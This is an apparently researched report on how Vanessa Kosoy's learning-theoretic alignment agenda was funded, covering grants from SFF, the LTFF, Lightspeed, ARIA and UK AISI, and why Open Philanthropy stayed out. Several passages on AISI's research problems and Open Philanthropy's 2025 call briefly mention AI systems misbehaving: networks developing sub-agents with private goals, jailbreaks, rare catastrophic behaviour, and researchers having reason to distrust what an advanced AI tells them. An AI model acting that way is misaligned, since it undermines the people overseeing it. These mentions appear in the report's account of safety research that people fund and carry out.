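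ALTER's recommendation was $82,000, made up of a $60,000 speculation grant and a $22,000 matching pledge. Tallinn promised to match every dollar that ALTER received from outside donors by 31 March 2026, up to $22,000. ALTER hasn't published how much it collected. SFF introduced these pledges partly to make organizations less dependent on its money, and it gave applicants who accepted them a boost in the evaluation. None of CORAL's award depended on raising matching funds.

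Both awards were for general support, so CORAL could spend the money on whatever it needed most, including existing salaries. ALTER could also spend its award on Kosoy's agenda, but it had other projects to fund.

SFF divided its twelve recommenders into a main track of six and two tracks of three, one for projects concerned with freedom and the other for projects concerned with fairness. Recommenders often funded applicants outside their own track. SFF also created an artificial recommender whose valuations were the average of everyone's. An applicant's total was the sum of the awards from the three tracks and the artificial recommender. The table compares CORAL and ALTER with some other recipients that do theoretical alignment research. None of them received anything from the fairness track.

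| Recipient | Main track | Freedom track | Average recommender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| Timaeus | $80,000 | $195,000 | $1,000 | $276,000 |
| John Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
| David Lorell | $80,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | $230,000 |
| CORAL | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 |
| ALTER | $0 | $82,000 | $0 | $82,000 |

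CORAL had at least one supporter in each of two tracks, so its award didn't depend on a single person. The main track included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI and may have known Kosoy's work from her years as an associate there. But just over half of CORAL's money came from the freedom track, whose two named members, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, don't work for MIRI.

The award was small for the round. CORAL received about 0.4% of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended, a total well above the $10 million to $20 million SFF had expected. Wentworth and Lorell, who work together, received $488,000 between them, about three and a half times as much as CORAL's two researchers. CORAL may have asked for less or had more money from elsewhere, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the recommenders thought Wentworth and Lorell's research was that much better.

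AshGro's fee would leave CORAL with between $126,000 and $133,000 of its $140,000 award. If MIRI and the LTFF still paid Kosoy $100,000 separately, the group would need to raise only $300,000 a year, and the award would last a little over five months. If CORAL had to pay her salary too, the award would last about four months. The group probably spends less now if Szucs has left, but CORAL has not published a current budget or disclosed its reserves.

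### The UK's Alignment Project

A much larger source of money for alignment theory appeared in July 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project. An international group of funders, including ARIA, provided more than £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared that sum with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

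UK AISI made learning theory one of the project's research priorities. Most of the problems in its research agenda on the subject, *Learning Theory*, concern how neural networks develop during training and why they sometimes fail in new situations, but the agenda also includes several of Kosoy's problems and cites her work.

One is to prove a useful regret bound that still holds when some actions are irreversible and the true environment may not be among the learner's hypotheses. AISI suggested password-guessing games as a test. It wrote that such a bound would be the first formal way to address cases where one catastrophic action or a small error in the model destroys a safety guarantee.

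AISI also wanted a language for describing the world, with the time needed to plan well and to calculate regret growing only as a polynomial in the length of the description. Going from 20 symbols to 40 makes a calculation take 8 times as long if the time grows with the cube of the length, but about a million times as long if the time doubles with every added symbol. AISI wanted proofs about systems that could run in practice, so it pointed to languages that Kosoy had proposed in 2022 and 2023 as possible starting points.

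Another problem concerns goals that depend on things an AI can't observe, such as suffering or biodiversity. The true reward R\* may be impossible to identify from the data and occasional feedback that the AI receives. AISI asked whether a learner could at least find a lower limit R<sub>low</sub> and an upper limit R<sub>high</sub> such that

R<sub>low</sub> ≤ R\* ≤ R<sub>high</sub>

and whether the limits could be tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions. Suppose one action has a reward somewhere between 2 and 3, and another has a reward between −100 and 10. The second might be better, but an agent that guards against the worst case would choose the first.

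AISI asked about many AI systems that play the same game repeatedly, with new opponents each round. It wanted to know whether infra-Bayesian learners, or another class of learning algorithm, would settle into a state where no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. With ε = 0.1, for example, a player earning 2 could not get more than 2.1 by switching. AISI also asked whether Kosoy's theory could help detect parts of a single neural network that had begun to treat each other as agents with private goals.

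The list also included Kosoy's ambiguous online learning, published only in June 2025. AISI asked whether researchers could extend the theory to deep networks, and whether its measure of how hard rules are to learn could predict how well those networks resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

The citations show that someone at a government funder knew Kosoy's research well and saw uses for it in current AI systems, but they didn't commit AISI to funding her. Her research problems were a small part of a long list, and other mathematicians could apply to work on them.

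UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, less than 8% of the applications. By then new partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had helped raise the total funding to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project if AISI spent it all on those 60. CORAL was spending $400,000 a year, or roughly £300,000, so an average award would have covered the whole group for well over a year.

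CORAL's two host organizations were probably eligible, since UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed applications from researchers at nonprofits as well as universities and companies. But AISI normally paid monthly in arrears, after grantees had reported on agreed milestones, and considered one advance payment only in exceptional cases. A group spending $33,000 a month would have needed enough savings to pay salaries while waiting for each payment.

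AISI's announcement described three of the winning projects, from the nonprofit LawZero, a team led by economists at Yale and MIT, and researchers at Stanford. AISI also published a full list of awardees, but whether CORAL applied or is on that list remains unconfirmed. Kosoy's list of funders omits AISI, but that doesn't rule out a grant, because she may have posted her appeal before November 2025, when AISI expected to make its first decisions.

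AISI initially planned to open another round in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely. The institute expects to run other academic grant programmes. Kosoy's place in Moran's group at the Technion might help with those, since a university could apply to programmes that a small American project could not.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is the more immediate prospect. It expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 round and plans to announce the results in the autumn. Applicants need a speculation grant to be sure the recommenders will consider them. CORAL received one in 2025, but neither CORAL nor SFF has said whether CORAL applied again.

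## How much money there was and whose it was

Published grants to Kosoy's group for the learning-theoretic agenda total $656,900. Jaan Tallinn provided about 70% of that through two grant programmes, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) provided the rest. The real total is higher, because the sums from ARIA and the donor lottery and most of what MIRI paid are not public. ALTER received another $505,000 that its funders labelled as general support, and nobody outside ALTER knows how much of it was spent on the agenda.

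The $656,900 consists of two LTFF grants of $100,000 each, $316,900 from Lightspeed and $140,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended for CORAL in 2025. The CORAL award was also formally general support, but CORAL exists only to work on the agenda.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity that tries to prevent suffering on a vast scale, especially from advanced AI, also gave small grants to two people outside the group for work on infra-Bayesianism. Its *CLR Fund* page lists £9,600 for Lukas Holter Melgaard to spend three months summarizing Kosoy's theory, and $9,000 for Paul Rapoport's research on how infra-Bayesian agents play games in large populations. The grants total about $21,000.

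### The known payments

| Group | Date | Payer | Recipient | Sum | Purpose | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the agenda | November 2020 | LTFF | Kosoy | $100,000 | Her research | Published by the Long-Term Future Fund |
| For the agenda | June 2022 | Center on Long-Term Risk | Lukas Holter Melgaard | £9,600 | Summary of infra-Bayesianism | Listed as paid |
| For the agenda | January 2023 | LTFF | Kosoy | $100,000 | Half her stipend for two years | Published by the fund |
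| For the agenda | 2023 | Tallinn, through Lightspeed | ALTER | $316,900 | Learning-theoretic and mathematical research | Sum from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, restriction from ALTER |
| For the agenda | October 2023 | Center on Long-Term Risk | Paul Rapoport | $9,000 | Infra-Bayesian game theory | Listed as paid |
| For the agenda | 2025 | Tallinn, through SFF | CORAL | $140,000 | General support | Recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund; full payment unconfirmed |
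| For ALTER | 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | ALTER | Unclear, probably small | Start-up costs | Payment certain, sum not |
| For ALTER | By December 2021 | LTFF | Manheim | $70,000 | Salary while he set up ALTER | Published by the fund |
| For ALTER | First half of 2022 | Tallinn, through SFF | ALTER | $400,000 | General support | Listed by SFF |
| For ALTER | 2023 | Tallinn, through Lightspeed | ALTER | $23,000 | General costs, then learning theory | Sum certain; ALTER credits SFF |
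| For ALTER | 2025 | Tallinn, through SFF | ALTER | $82,000 | General support or AI policy | Sources differ on purpose; $22,000 depended on matching donations |
| For ALTER | 2025 | Open Philanthropy | ALTER | Unknown | AI policy | Announced by ALTER |
| FTX | 2022 | FTX Future Fund | ALTER | $320,000 | Operations | Mostly returned |
| FTX | 2022 | FTX regrantor | ALTER | Unknown | A mathematician's salary | May be part of the $320,000 |
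| Unknown or unconfirmed | 2015 to 2022 | MIRI | Kosoy | Unknown | Work as a research associate | Support certain, sum not |
| Unknown or unconfirmed | 2023 to 2024 | MIRI | Kosoy | $100,000 promised | Half her stipend | Full payment unconfirmed |
| Unknown or unconfirmed | From 2023 | Donor lottery winner | The American project, now CORAL | Unknown | A researcher's salary | Named as a source by Kosoy |
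| Unknown or unconfirmed | 2024 to 2025 | ARIA | ALTER | Unknown | Research on regret bounds and ambiguous learning | Confirmed by ARIA and Kosoy |

### Why the rows should not be added together

With pounds converted to dollars, the figures in the table add up to about $1.67 million, but the agenda received much less than that from these payments. The largest overcount is the FTX grant, most of which ALTER gave back. The amounts of the FTX regrant and the lottery money aren't public, and adding them would partly count one job twice, because the lottery winner stepped in to pay for the position that FTX had funded.

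Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) lists ALTER's $400,000 as general support, and ALTER planned to spend it on conferences and a reserve. The $82,000 awarded in 2025 was also listed as general support, but probably none of it funded the agenda. In its mid-2025 update, ALTER (2025) thanked Open Philanthropy and two people who had made it SFF speculation grants, and said all this money was only for AI policy. Those grants made up $60,000 of the $82,000. The other $22,000 was a matching pledge, and by then Kosoy's team belonged to a separate organization.

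Excluding the $82,000 and Manheim's own salary grant, ALTER had $423,000 it could have spent on the agenda. Published funding for the group was therefore between $656,900, if none of the $423,000 went to the group, and $1,079,900, if all of it did. The lower figure seems more accurate, given ALTER's plans for the $400,000. Neither figure includes whatever part of the FTX money ALTER had already spent on its mathematician.

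Adding the EA Forum entry's total for SFF to SFF's own figure for Lightspeed would count the disputed $23,000 twice.

If ARIA's payment became public, part of it would probably have to be subtracted as well. ALTER described its income from contracts, overheads and reimbursements, notably from work for ARIA and the RAND Corporation, as unrestricted. It could spend this money on projects that its grants didn't cover, including lobbying. So Kosoy's project seems to have brought in some money for the rest of the charity.

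### The total against a year's spending

The published payments, which ran from November 2020 into 2025, total $656,900. That would last about 20 months at the $400,000 a year that Kosoy reported in her Manifund appeal. The group was smaller at first, so this comparison exaggerates how much is missing, but a rough count of salaries also suggests that the published figures omit a good deal of money.

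Kosoy worked for a little over four and a half years between her first LTFF grant and the middle of 2025. Vadim Weinstein probably worked for less than a year, Gergely Szucs for about a year and a half, and Alex Appel for at least a year on the American project. If each of these roughly eight years of work cost as much as Kosoy's stipend of roughly $100,000, pay alone came to about $800,000. Published grants for the agenda before SFF's 2025 award totaled $516,900, so other funders would have paid about $280,000, plus any overheads. The salaries of the other three are not public, so the real gap could be considerably larger or smaller.

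The year of $400,000 in spending probably fell later than the appeal alone suggests. ALTER reported in mid-2025 that Szucs had decided to leave, and the appeal names only Kosoy and Appel as the team, so Kosoy most likely wrote it around that time or later. Unless the LTFF and MIRI kept paying Kosoy's stipend after 2024, they would have covered it for at most about half of that year, or $50,000 in total. ARIA, the lottery and SFF would then have paid for roughly $350,000 of the spending.

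The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) contribution that year is unclear. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists no award to ALTER or CORAL, though it lists recommended grants of $343,000 for Timaeus and $103,000 for Sam Eisenstat's theoretical research. Any SFF money Kosoy's group spent must therefore have come from the 2025 round or an older award. The most likely older source is the Lightspeed grant, which Kosoy may have counted as SFF money.

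### How much came from Jaan Tallinn

SFF and Lightspeed look like two funders, but Tallinn paid for every award that either of them made to ALTER or CORAL. The Future of Life Institute also put money into SFF's round in late 2023, and none of it went to ALTER. Tallinn's awards come to $961,900:

$400,000 + $339,900 + $140,000 + $82,000 = $961,900

Of this, $456,900 was for the agenda, which is about 70% of the $656,900.

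Tallinn's share of everything the group received was lower, because the missing sums came mostly from other people. An equal share of ARIA's maximum first-year budget would be about £159,000, or roughly $210,000. If ALTER received that much and MIRI paid the $100,000 it had promised, his share would fall to about 47%. The lottery money and MIRI's earlier payments would lower it further.

Some of his money also reached the other funders. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021* that the LTFF had received $675,000 from him through SFF. He gave the fund another $761,659 through Lightspeed and SFF in late 2023, after it had approved Kosoy's second grant. SFF also recommended $54,000 of his money for MIRI in 2024, when MIRI was due to be paying half of Kosoy's stipend. These indirect contributions add little to his share. Even if the LTFF had saved the whole $675,000 for the 16-month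 period in which it made the second grant, that money would have been less than 6% of what the fund paid out in that period.

Tallinn has more say over SFF's grants than a donor to a pooled fund normally would. He decides how much to defer to each recommender, and he can adjust the final amounts. There is no public sign that he used this power for or against Kosoy, or that he has assessed the mathematics himself.

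### Open Philanthropy's indirect share

Open Philanthropy is not known to have made a grant for the agenda, but it supported organizations that paid Kosoy. In 2017 it granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. MIRI's budget had been about $1.75 million in 2016. If MIRI spent at least that much in each of the next three years, the grant covered at most 71% of its spending and, by the same proportion, at most 71% of what it paid Kosoy. This estimate doesn't apply to the half-stipend of 2023 and 2024, which came from MIRI's later income.

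The same method works for Kosoy's second LTFF grant. According to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, in *April 2023*, the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. The average was about $37,000, so Kosoy's $100,000 was well above it. If every donor's money is spread evenly over every grant, a donor's share of hers is

share = $100,000 × D / $12,160,000

where D is the amount that the donor contributed to the $12.16 million. Each $1 million from Open Philanthropy would therefore account for about $8,200 of Kosoy's grant. If it contributed $3 million, its share would be about $24,700, and it would have had to supply more than half of the fund's money for its share to exceed $50,000. The $3 million is only an example, since Open Philanthropy's actual contribution for those months is unconfirmed.

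Such a share doesn't mean that Open Philanthropy decided to fund the agenda. Donors to a pooled fund leave the choice of grants to its managers, and Oliver Habryka of the LTFF made the case for Kosoy. The fund's chair, Asya Bergal, worked for Open Philanthropy, but she warned in a piece written with colleagues that a grant from the fund didn't make a recipient more likely to get money from her employer, and that a rejection didn't make an applicant less likely to. Open Philanthropy itself decided to make the 2025 grant to ALTER, but that money was restricted to AI policy.

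The share also doesn't show what would have happened without Open Philanthropy. Suppose a donor gives $3 million of a fund's $12 million. By the proportional method, that donor pays for $25,000 of a $100,000 grant. If the donor withdrew the money, the managers would drop the lowest-rated grants until they had saved $3 million, rather than cut every grant by a quarter. A highly rated grant would keep all its funding and one near the bottom would lose all of it, so the proportional figure is wrong in both cases.

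With moderately less money, the Long-Term Future Fund would probably still have funded Kosoy, because her grant was probably not among its lowest priorities. In 2020 Habryka was more excited about her grant than about any other in the round, and the fund renewed its support just after raising its standard for grants.

### How many people made the choice

Eight funders or programmes paid for work on the agenda: MIRI, the LTFF, the FTX regrantor, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the lottery winner, Lightspeed, ARIA and SFF. Several of them relied on the same people, so support was less broad than it sounds.

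Habryka wrote the case for both of Kosoy's LTFF grants and led the team that ran Lightspeed. Lightspeed had its own evaluators, so he didn't choose its grants alone, but in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* he pointed applicants to past LTFF and SFF grants as good examples of what it wanted to fund. MIRI's opinion also counted more than once. MIRI itself paid Kosoy, its researchers were among the referees for her first LTFF grant, and two of its leaders were SFF recommenders in 2025.

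ARIA's decision was the most clearly independent, since it had its own expert reviewers. The Center on Long-Term Risk also decided independently, by a majority vote of its fund managers, but it paid outsiders very little and never funded Kosoy's group. The names of the FTX regrantor and the lottery winner are not public, so it is impossible to tell whether they had talked to the same referees or were even two different people.

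Perhaps five or six separate judgements led to the funding of Kosoy's group, counting those of MIRI, Habryka, ARIA, the two unnamed donors and the evaluators in Tallinn's programmes. Its recent funding is less varied. SFF made the latest known award in 2025, and everyone who recommended it was advising Tallinn on how to spend his money.

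## Why no large philanthropic funder took it on

Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, has made no confirmed grant for the learning-theoretic agenda. It has never publicly said why, and there is no public record of an application or a refusal. Any explanation is therefore an inference from what it chose to fund. The most likely explanation is that Open Philanthropy preferred theory about neural networks and doubted it could judge more general research on agents. The group's small budget and its base in Israel explain very little.

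### What the grant records show

Kosoy did not name Open Philanthropy among the sources of the $400,000 her group spent in the year before her Manifund appeal. A 2025 list of recent AI grants from Open Philanthropy doesn't include Kosoy, Appel, ALTER or CORAL. The list is weak evidence, because it covers only 25 of the more than 320 AI grants Open Philanthropy reported, and it also omits the AI policy grant that ALTER announced that year.

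*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, does list Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) as a funder of the agenda, along with the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), ARIA and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It gives no amounts or dates. Each entry in the survey was based on only about two hours of work, and this one may have mistaken ALTER's policy grant for a grant to Kosoy's research. It may also refer to the $660,000 that Open Philanthropy gave for research expenses to MATS, the training programme in which Kosoy mentored participants. The survey used only public information, so a direct grant for the agenda should have left some other trace. The listing of UK AISI is also unconfirmed.

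Two other large private donors did support the agenda. The FTX Future Fund gave through a single regrantor, and Jaan Tallinn made fairly small awards that his advisers recommended. The main puzzle is why Open Philanthropy did not take it on. Its AI programme had given more than $450 million by 2025, and less than 0.1% of that would have paid for a year of CORAL's work.

### An earlier verdict on MIRI's mathematics

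In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers and some outside academics to review similar research, MIRI's papers on the foundations of agency. It tentatively concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. It also thought the research had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other work it might support.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 that year despite such doubts, partly because it thought MIRI had done good in ways unrelated to its technical research. It gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017, after a respected machine-learning researcher wrote a very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

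Kosoy worked on some of the same problems as MIRI, so Open Philanthropy's staff may have had similar doubts about her work. But they judged MIRI's work two years before she set out her agenda and four years before infra-Bayesianism, so their judgment can't have covered either. The 2017 grant suggests that one strong review from a trusted expert could matter a great deal, but Open Philanthropy isn't known to have asked for such a review of Kosoy's work.

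### The kinds of theory it paid for

In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $16.6 million for alignment research in a single round, funded by Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of its grants. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* names 24 recipients, who studied questions such as how to interpret neural networks, improve human feedback and make AI systems truthful. As the title indicates, the round was only for projects that worked with deep learning. Kosoy's research was outside that scope, so her absence from the list is no evidence about the quality of her work.

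Open Philanthropy's next big call for proposals, in 2025, shows more clearly how it saw theory. It planned to give about $40 million and described 21 research areas, starring its favourites and marking others with a dagger to warn applicants that it would set a high bar (Open Philanthropy, 2025). Two of the areas were especially suitable for mathematicians.

Open Philanthropy said that one of its favourite topics for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds was how to estimate the chance that an AI model will misbehave when the misbehaviour is too rare to find by testing. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. Theorists hope to estimate the probability from the model's internal workings instead. They can first try their methods on events that are common enough to count directly,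 to check whether the estimates are accurate. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, had worked on the problem, and Open Philanthropy had given it two grants of general support in 2022.

The other area was the theory of inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a neural network to learn one pattern from its training data when many others would fit equally well. Applicants had to avoid relying heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic settings and check their claims against real neural networks. Kosoy's regret bounds would be hard to reconcile with these conditions, because they concern learning algorithms designed so that she could prove things about them, and language models aren't built that way.

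Open Philanthropy preferred experiments wherever they could settle a question. But no experiment can cover every possible input, and researchers may have reason to distrust what an advanced AI system tells them, so it also wanted theory that would hold for systems much more capable than today's. Kosoy would agree with most of this, but she and Open Philanthropy differed over whether to start with the neural networks that companies already use or with a general account of agents.

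Open Philanthropy's 2025 call allowed for foundational research on how to identify agents, which kinds of minds remain stable when they reflect on themselves, and how an AI's goals differ from its beliefs. Kosoy works on several of these questions. But Open Philanthropy marked this area with a dagger and warned that such research had long had an intellectual appeal "out of proportion to its tractability". It wanted applicants to connect their ideas with experiments where they could, for example by testing a definition of agency in a simulated world where something like agents might emerge.

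The staff knew about Kosoy's programme, because they cited her account of it in the call as an example of writing that explains and defends a research agenda. They cited critiques of other agendas in the same place, so the citation wasn't an endorsement. But ignorance of the agenda can't explain the lack of a grant after 2025.

A preference for theory about neural networks predicts that Open Philanthropy would fund mathematicians whose results it could test on such networks. Its grants mostly fit:

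| Recipient | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, University of Texas at Austin | $1,650,000 over three years | AI safety and computational complexity |
| Timaeus | $1,557,000 | How neural networks develop during training |
| Alignment Research Center | $1,515,000 in two grants | General support for theory and tests of AI models |
| Tom Goldstein, University of Maryland | $350,000 over three years | How neural networks generalize |
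| Samet Oymak, University of Michigan | $100,000 | Theory and experiments on overseeing AI |
| Toryn Klassen, University of Toronto | $80,000 | AI alignment |
| Ben Levinstein, University of Illinois | $80,000 | AI alignment |

Aaronson's grant is the hardest for this explanation to account for. Good Ventures describes his subject as the intersection of AI safety and computational complexity theory, which studies how much time or memory a computation needs. That is pure mathematics, and at $550,000 a year the grant was larger than CORAL's whole budget. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, however, Aaronson expected the project to put him in regular contact with people developing complexity theory for interpreting AI systems. He also offered his group's help to anyone in alignment with a problem in theoretical computer science. Open Philanthropy was paying for a well-known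 theorist to work on other people's questions as well as his own, whereas Kosoy was asking funders to back a programme she had designed herself.

### Who could judge the work

Open Philanthropy warned applicants that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones in foundational research on agency, new AI architectures, and entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence. The warning wasn't aimed at Kosoy in particular, but her agenda could have fallen under two of these three areas.

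Other funders had the same difficulty. Oliver Habryka relied on references for both of Kosoy's grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). A Manifund regrantor who helps run MATS gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he says he thought large funders were moving away from research on the foundations of agency and hoped people like him could fill the gap. But he didn't know how to evaluate such work himself, so he preferred to pay an organization that did. Donors who reason like this will support programmes that select researchers, so a group like CORAL benefits only if one of those programmes selects it.

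If funders held back because they lacked the expertise to judge the work, those with better reviewers should have been more willing to fund it. ARIA had expert reviewers and chose Kosoy's group in 2024. UK AISI's staff knew the work well enough to include several of her problems in their research agenda. Both cases fit this explanation, but two are too few to confirm it, and both bodies were also looking specifically for mathematics.

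A funder that can't judge proposals may be right to reject all of them, even when it believes that one is excellent. Suppose it receives 50 theoretical proposals at $400,000 each, of which one will produce something worth $10 million and the rest will produce nothing. A proposal picked at random is worth $200,000 on average ($10 million / 50), half of what it costs, so the funder should reject them all. But if it hires a reviewer who is just good enough to narrow the list to ten without losing the good one, each of the ten is worth $1 million on average, and the funder should accept all ten.

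By 2025 it was easier to find a reviewer for Kosoy's work, because her paper with Appel built on Dylan Foster's theory and other specialists in that theory could assess it. Before 2024 a reviewer would have had to work through long forum posts with their own notation, so the shortage of formal papers probably made it harder to find qualified reviewers. The shortage is less convincing as a separate explanation for the lack of funding, since Open Philanthropy's 2025 call cited many forum posts, including Kosoy's.

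The timing also makes it hard to tell whether papers would have helped. Open Philanthropy accepted proposals until 15 April 2025, and Appel and Kosoy announced their first joint paper only five days earlier. The paper on ambiguous online learning came out in June. Kosoy's thesis was available, but a master's thesis on bandits is a modest credential compared with those of the professors who dominated the 2022 round. If formal publication was the main obstacle, a large grant should be more likely from 2025 onwards, but CORAL hasn't announced one.

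### Money, location and timing

The agenda might have been too small to justify the staff time needed to review it. The average grant in Open Philanthropy's AI programme was about $1.4 million, more than three times CORAL's annual spending, though recent grants included $18,548 for a website on AI and biology and $20,000 for hackathon prizes. Open Philanthropy gave Oymak $100,000, and Levinstein and Klassen $80,000 each. It also gave individuals a total of $113,372 for work and study, so Kosoy wouldn't have needed an organization to receive a grant. A small grant takes little effort if the staff already know the recipient, as with the nonprofits SecureBio and Epoch, which both appear more than once among the 25 recent grants. But reviewing a new theory of learning could take weeks, however little the applicant wanted.

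Location is an even weaker explanation. One recipient in the 2022 round was Yonatan Belinkov, who studies the inner workings of language models at the Technion, where Kosoy later began her doctorate. Belinkov was a faculty member with a university to administer his grant, and Kosoy had no such university at the time. But ALTER could receive foreign grants, and Open Philanthropy eventually paid it for policy work.

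Open Philanthropy didn't usually leave groups to smaller funders, so their support for Kosoy's group may not explain why it stayed out. It gave Timaeus more than $1.5 million, although SFF supported Timaeus too. If smaller funders' support had been the reason, Open Philanthropy should have become more interested when Kosoy's group lost money. According to a grant description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *University of Maryland — Research on Neural Network Generalization*, Open Philanthropy invited applications from FTX grantees who had lost their funding when FTX collapsed. Goldstein received his $350,000 that way. ALTER had lost the money for its mathematician and was looking for replacement funding, but it isn't known whether it applied.

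The agenda now has fewer small funders. According to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, the LTFF no longer accepts applications, and a new Transformative AI Fund has replaced it. Kosoy's group can apply to the new fund, but it has no commitment to her work.

Expectations about when dangerous AI will arrive probably had some influence. A programme that may need decades is worth less to a funder who expects to have only a few years. Kosoy told Petillo that arrival within ten years seemed "a little extreme" and that several decades were more realistic. MIRI had moved from mathematics to policy because it thought there was too little time to develop the theory. If Open Philanthropy had drawn the same conclusion, it should have stopped funding slow theoretical work. Instead it committed three years of support to Aaronson and asked for research that might apply to superintelligence.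 Short timelines could have made its staff less patient with Kosoy's approach, but they don't explain why other theorists received money.

Another possibility is that nobody asked Open Philanthropy for money. Kosoy and ALTER sought money from many funders, and ALTER reported applying to several organizations for her agenda but didn't name them. Open Philanthropy may have been one of them. Applying in 2025 would have taken little effort, since the first step was a 300-word statement. But Open Philanthropy also told anyone considering an area marked with a dagger to choose a different one if possible, and a researcher could sensibly have taken this as a polite no. The public record doesn't show whether Open Philanthropy rejected an application or Kosoy never wrote one. If the warning discouraged her from applying, the cause was still the same doubts that might have led to a refusal.

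### The main criticisms and the replies

Critics of research like Kosoy's mostly object that it is too far removed from existing AI systems. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy wrote that progress in understanding agency had been extremely difficult and detached from real AI. It acknowledged that this was partly because the research concerns powerful systems that nobody has built yet. If companies create dangerous AI by training ever larger neural networks, a guarantee for a different kind of algorithm may arrive too late to use.

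In her answers to Petillo, Kosoy said that nobody can yet explain why deep learning works. In theory, one neural network sometimes can't feasibly learn to imitate another, yet networks succeed on many real problems, presumably because the world has some helpful structure. Mathematicians have described that structure only for very simple networks. She would rather build on the parts of learning theory that people understand. She also said that today's algorithms might not be the ones that lead to AGI, and that a definition of alignment shouldn't depend on any of them.

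She also doubted that imitating people would be enough. A language model learns from human writing, but she argued that a system would have to plan and model the world better than any human to protect it from dangerous AI. It would then be working far outside its training data, where nobody knows whether its good behavior would continue. This is a strong argument that theory would be useful, but a weaker one for her particular theory, because her results will apply directly to neural networks only if somebody also finds the missing theory of deep learning.

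Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, led it until 2024 and later became director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, has made a related objection. In a comment under *Why I funded PIBBSS*, she says that she had seen many intriguing theoretical projects come to nothing because they had no practical test to guide them. In her view, theorists working alone can't easily tell what to do next or whether they are making progress. Rather than drop projects that lacked a test, she wanted researchers to look for one and to turn their ideas into predictions about real systems or into better designs.

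Adam Scholl, another commenter, replied that Darwin, Carnot and Shannon hadn't depended much on quick feedback from the systems of their day. Sadi Carnot worked out the limits on the efficiency of heat engines, and Claude Shannon founded the mathematical theory of communication. Lucas Teixeira, the research director of PIBBSS, agreed that new sciences often use unusual kinds of evidence, but he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had gained nothing from the engines and communication systems around them. The examples seem to support Teixeira's view more than Scholl's. Carnot could reason abstractly about engines because steam engines already existed and engineers knew a lot about them. Kosoy has no superintelligent agent to study, though she can study people, animals and present-day AI.

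Kosoy also gets feedback from the mathematics itself. She has had to withdraw a conjecture because it was false, and other researchers can find errors in her proofs. This protects her from mistakes in reasoning, but it doesn't show whether her definitions describe anything that matters, which is what worries Ammann.

A more specific objection concerns infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which an agent's goals depend on which computations the universe is running. In Kosoy's original version, the agent can never prefer that a computation not run. It could therefore never regard a life of pure suffering as worse than no life at all, which conflicts with most people's values. This was a serious flaw in a theory meant to represent human values, but the mathematics was clear enough for someone to identify the cause. Marcus Ogren has since worked on a version without this restriction, which the *Shallow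 review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists among the agenda's recent results.

Many readers never get far enough to raise such objections. David Matolcsi, the only critic the survey names for this agenda, had spent about three months on infra-Bayesianism in MATS with Kosoy as his mentor. In 2023 he advised newcomers who liked her questions to try answering them in their own way first, because they could easily spend months on the technical details without getting closer to an answer. He still supported her continuing the work. If a trained mathematician needs months to form an opinion of the agenda, a grant officer with many other proposals has little chance of forming one.

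Kosoy's supporters have tried to make the theory easier to learn. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* teaches it step by step, and Brittany Gelb's introduction explains why Bayesianism is inadequate for alignment. A funder can now understand the motivation in an afternoon, but would still need a specialist to judge whether the theorems are important.

### Whether staying out was a mistake

Open Philanthropy had good reasons to spend its money elsewhere. By Transformer's count, it spent roughly $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024, and CORAL's $400,000 would have been more than 3% of that. That $400,000 could have paid for several of the university grants in the table. Many of the researchers on those grants could test their ideas on existing models within months, and AI companies could use the results soon afterwards.

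Kosoy's results were also still far from her goal. In 2025, seven years after she set out the agenda, her group had no efficient algorithm for the general case and no regret bound that dealt with traps. A funder could admire the mathematics and still decide that success was too distant to justify a grant.

Open Philanthropy was sensible in one respect to leave the decision to MIRI, the LTFF and Tallinn's advisers, who were in closer contact with researchers who could follow the work. If Open Philanthropy's staff couldn't assess the work, they would have contributed money but no judgement. They might also have done harm, because a large funder that supports a difficult theory mainly for its author's reputation gives other theorists a reason to cultivate reputations instead of results.

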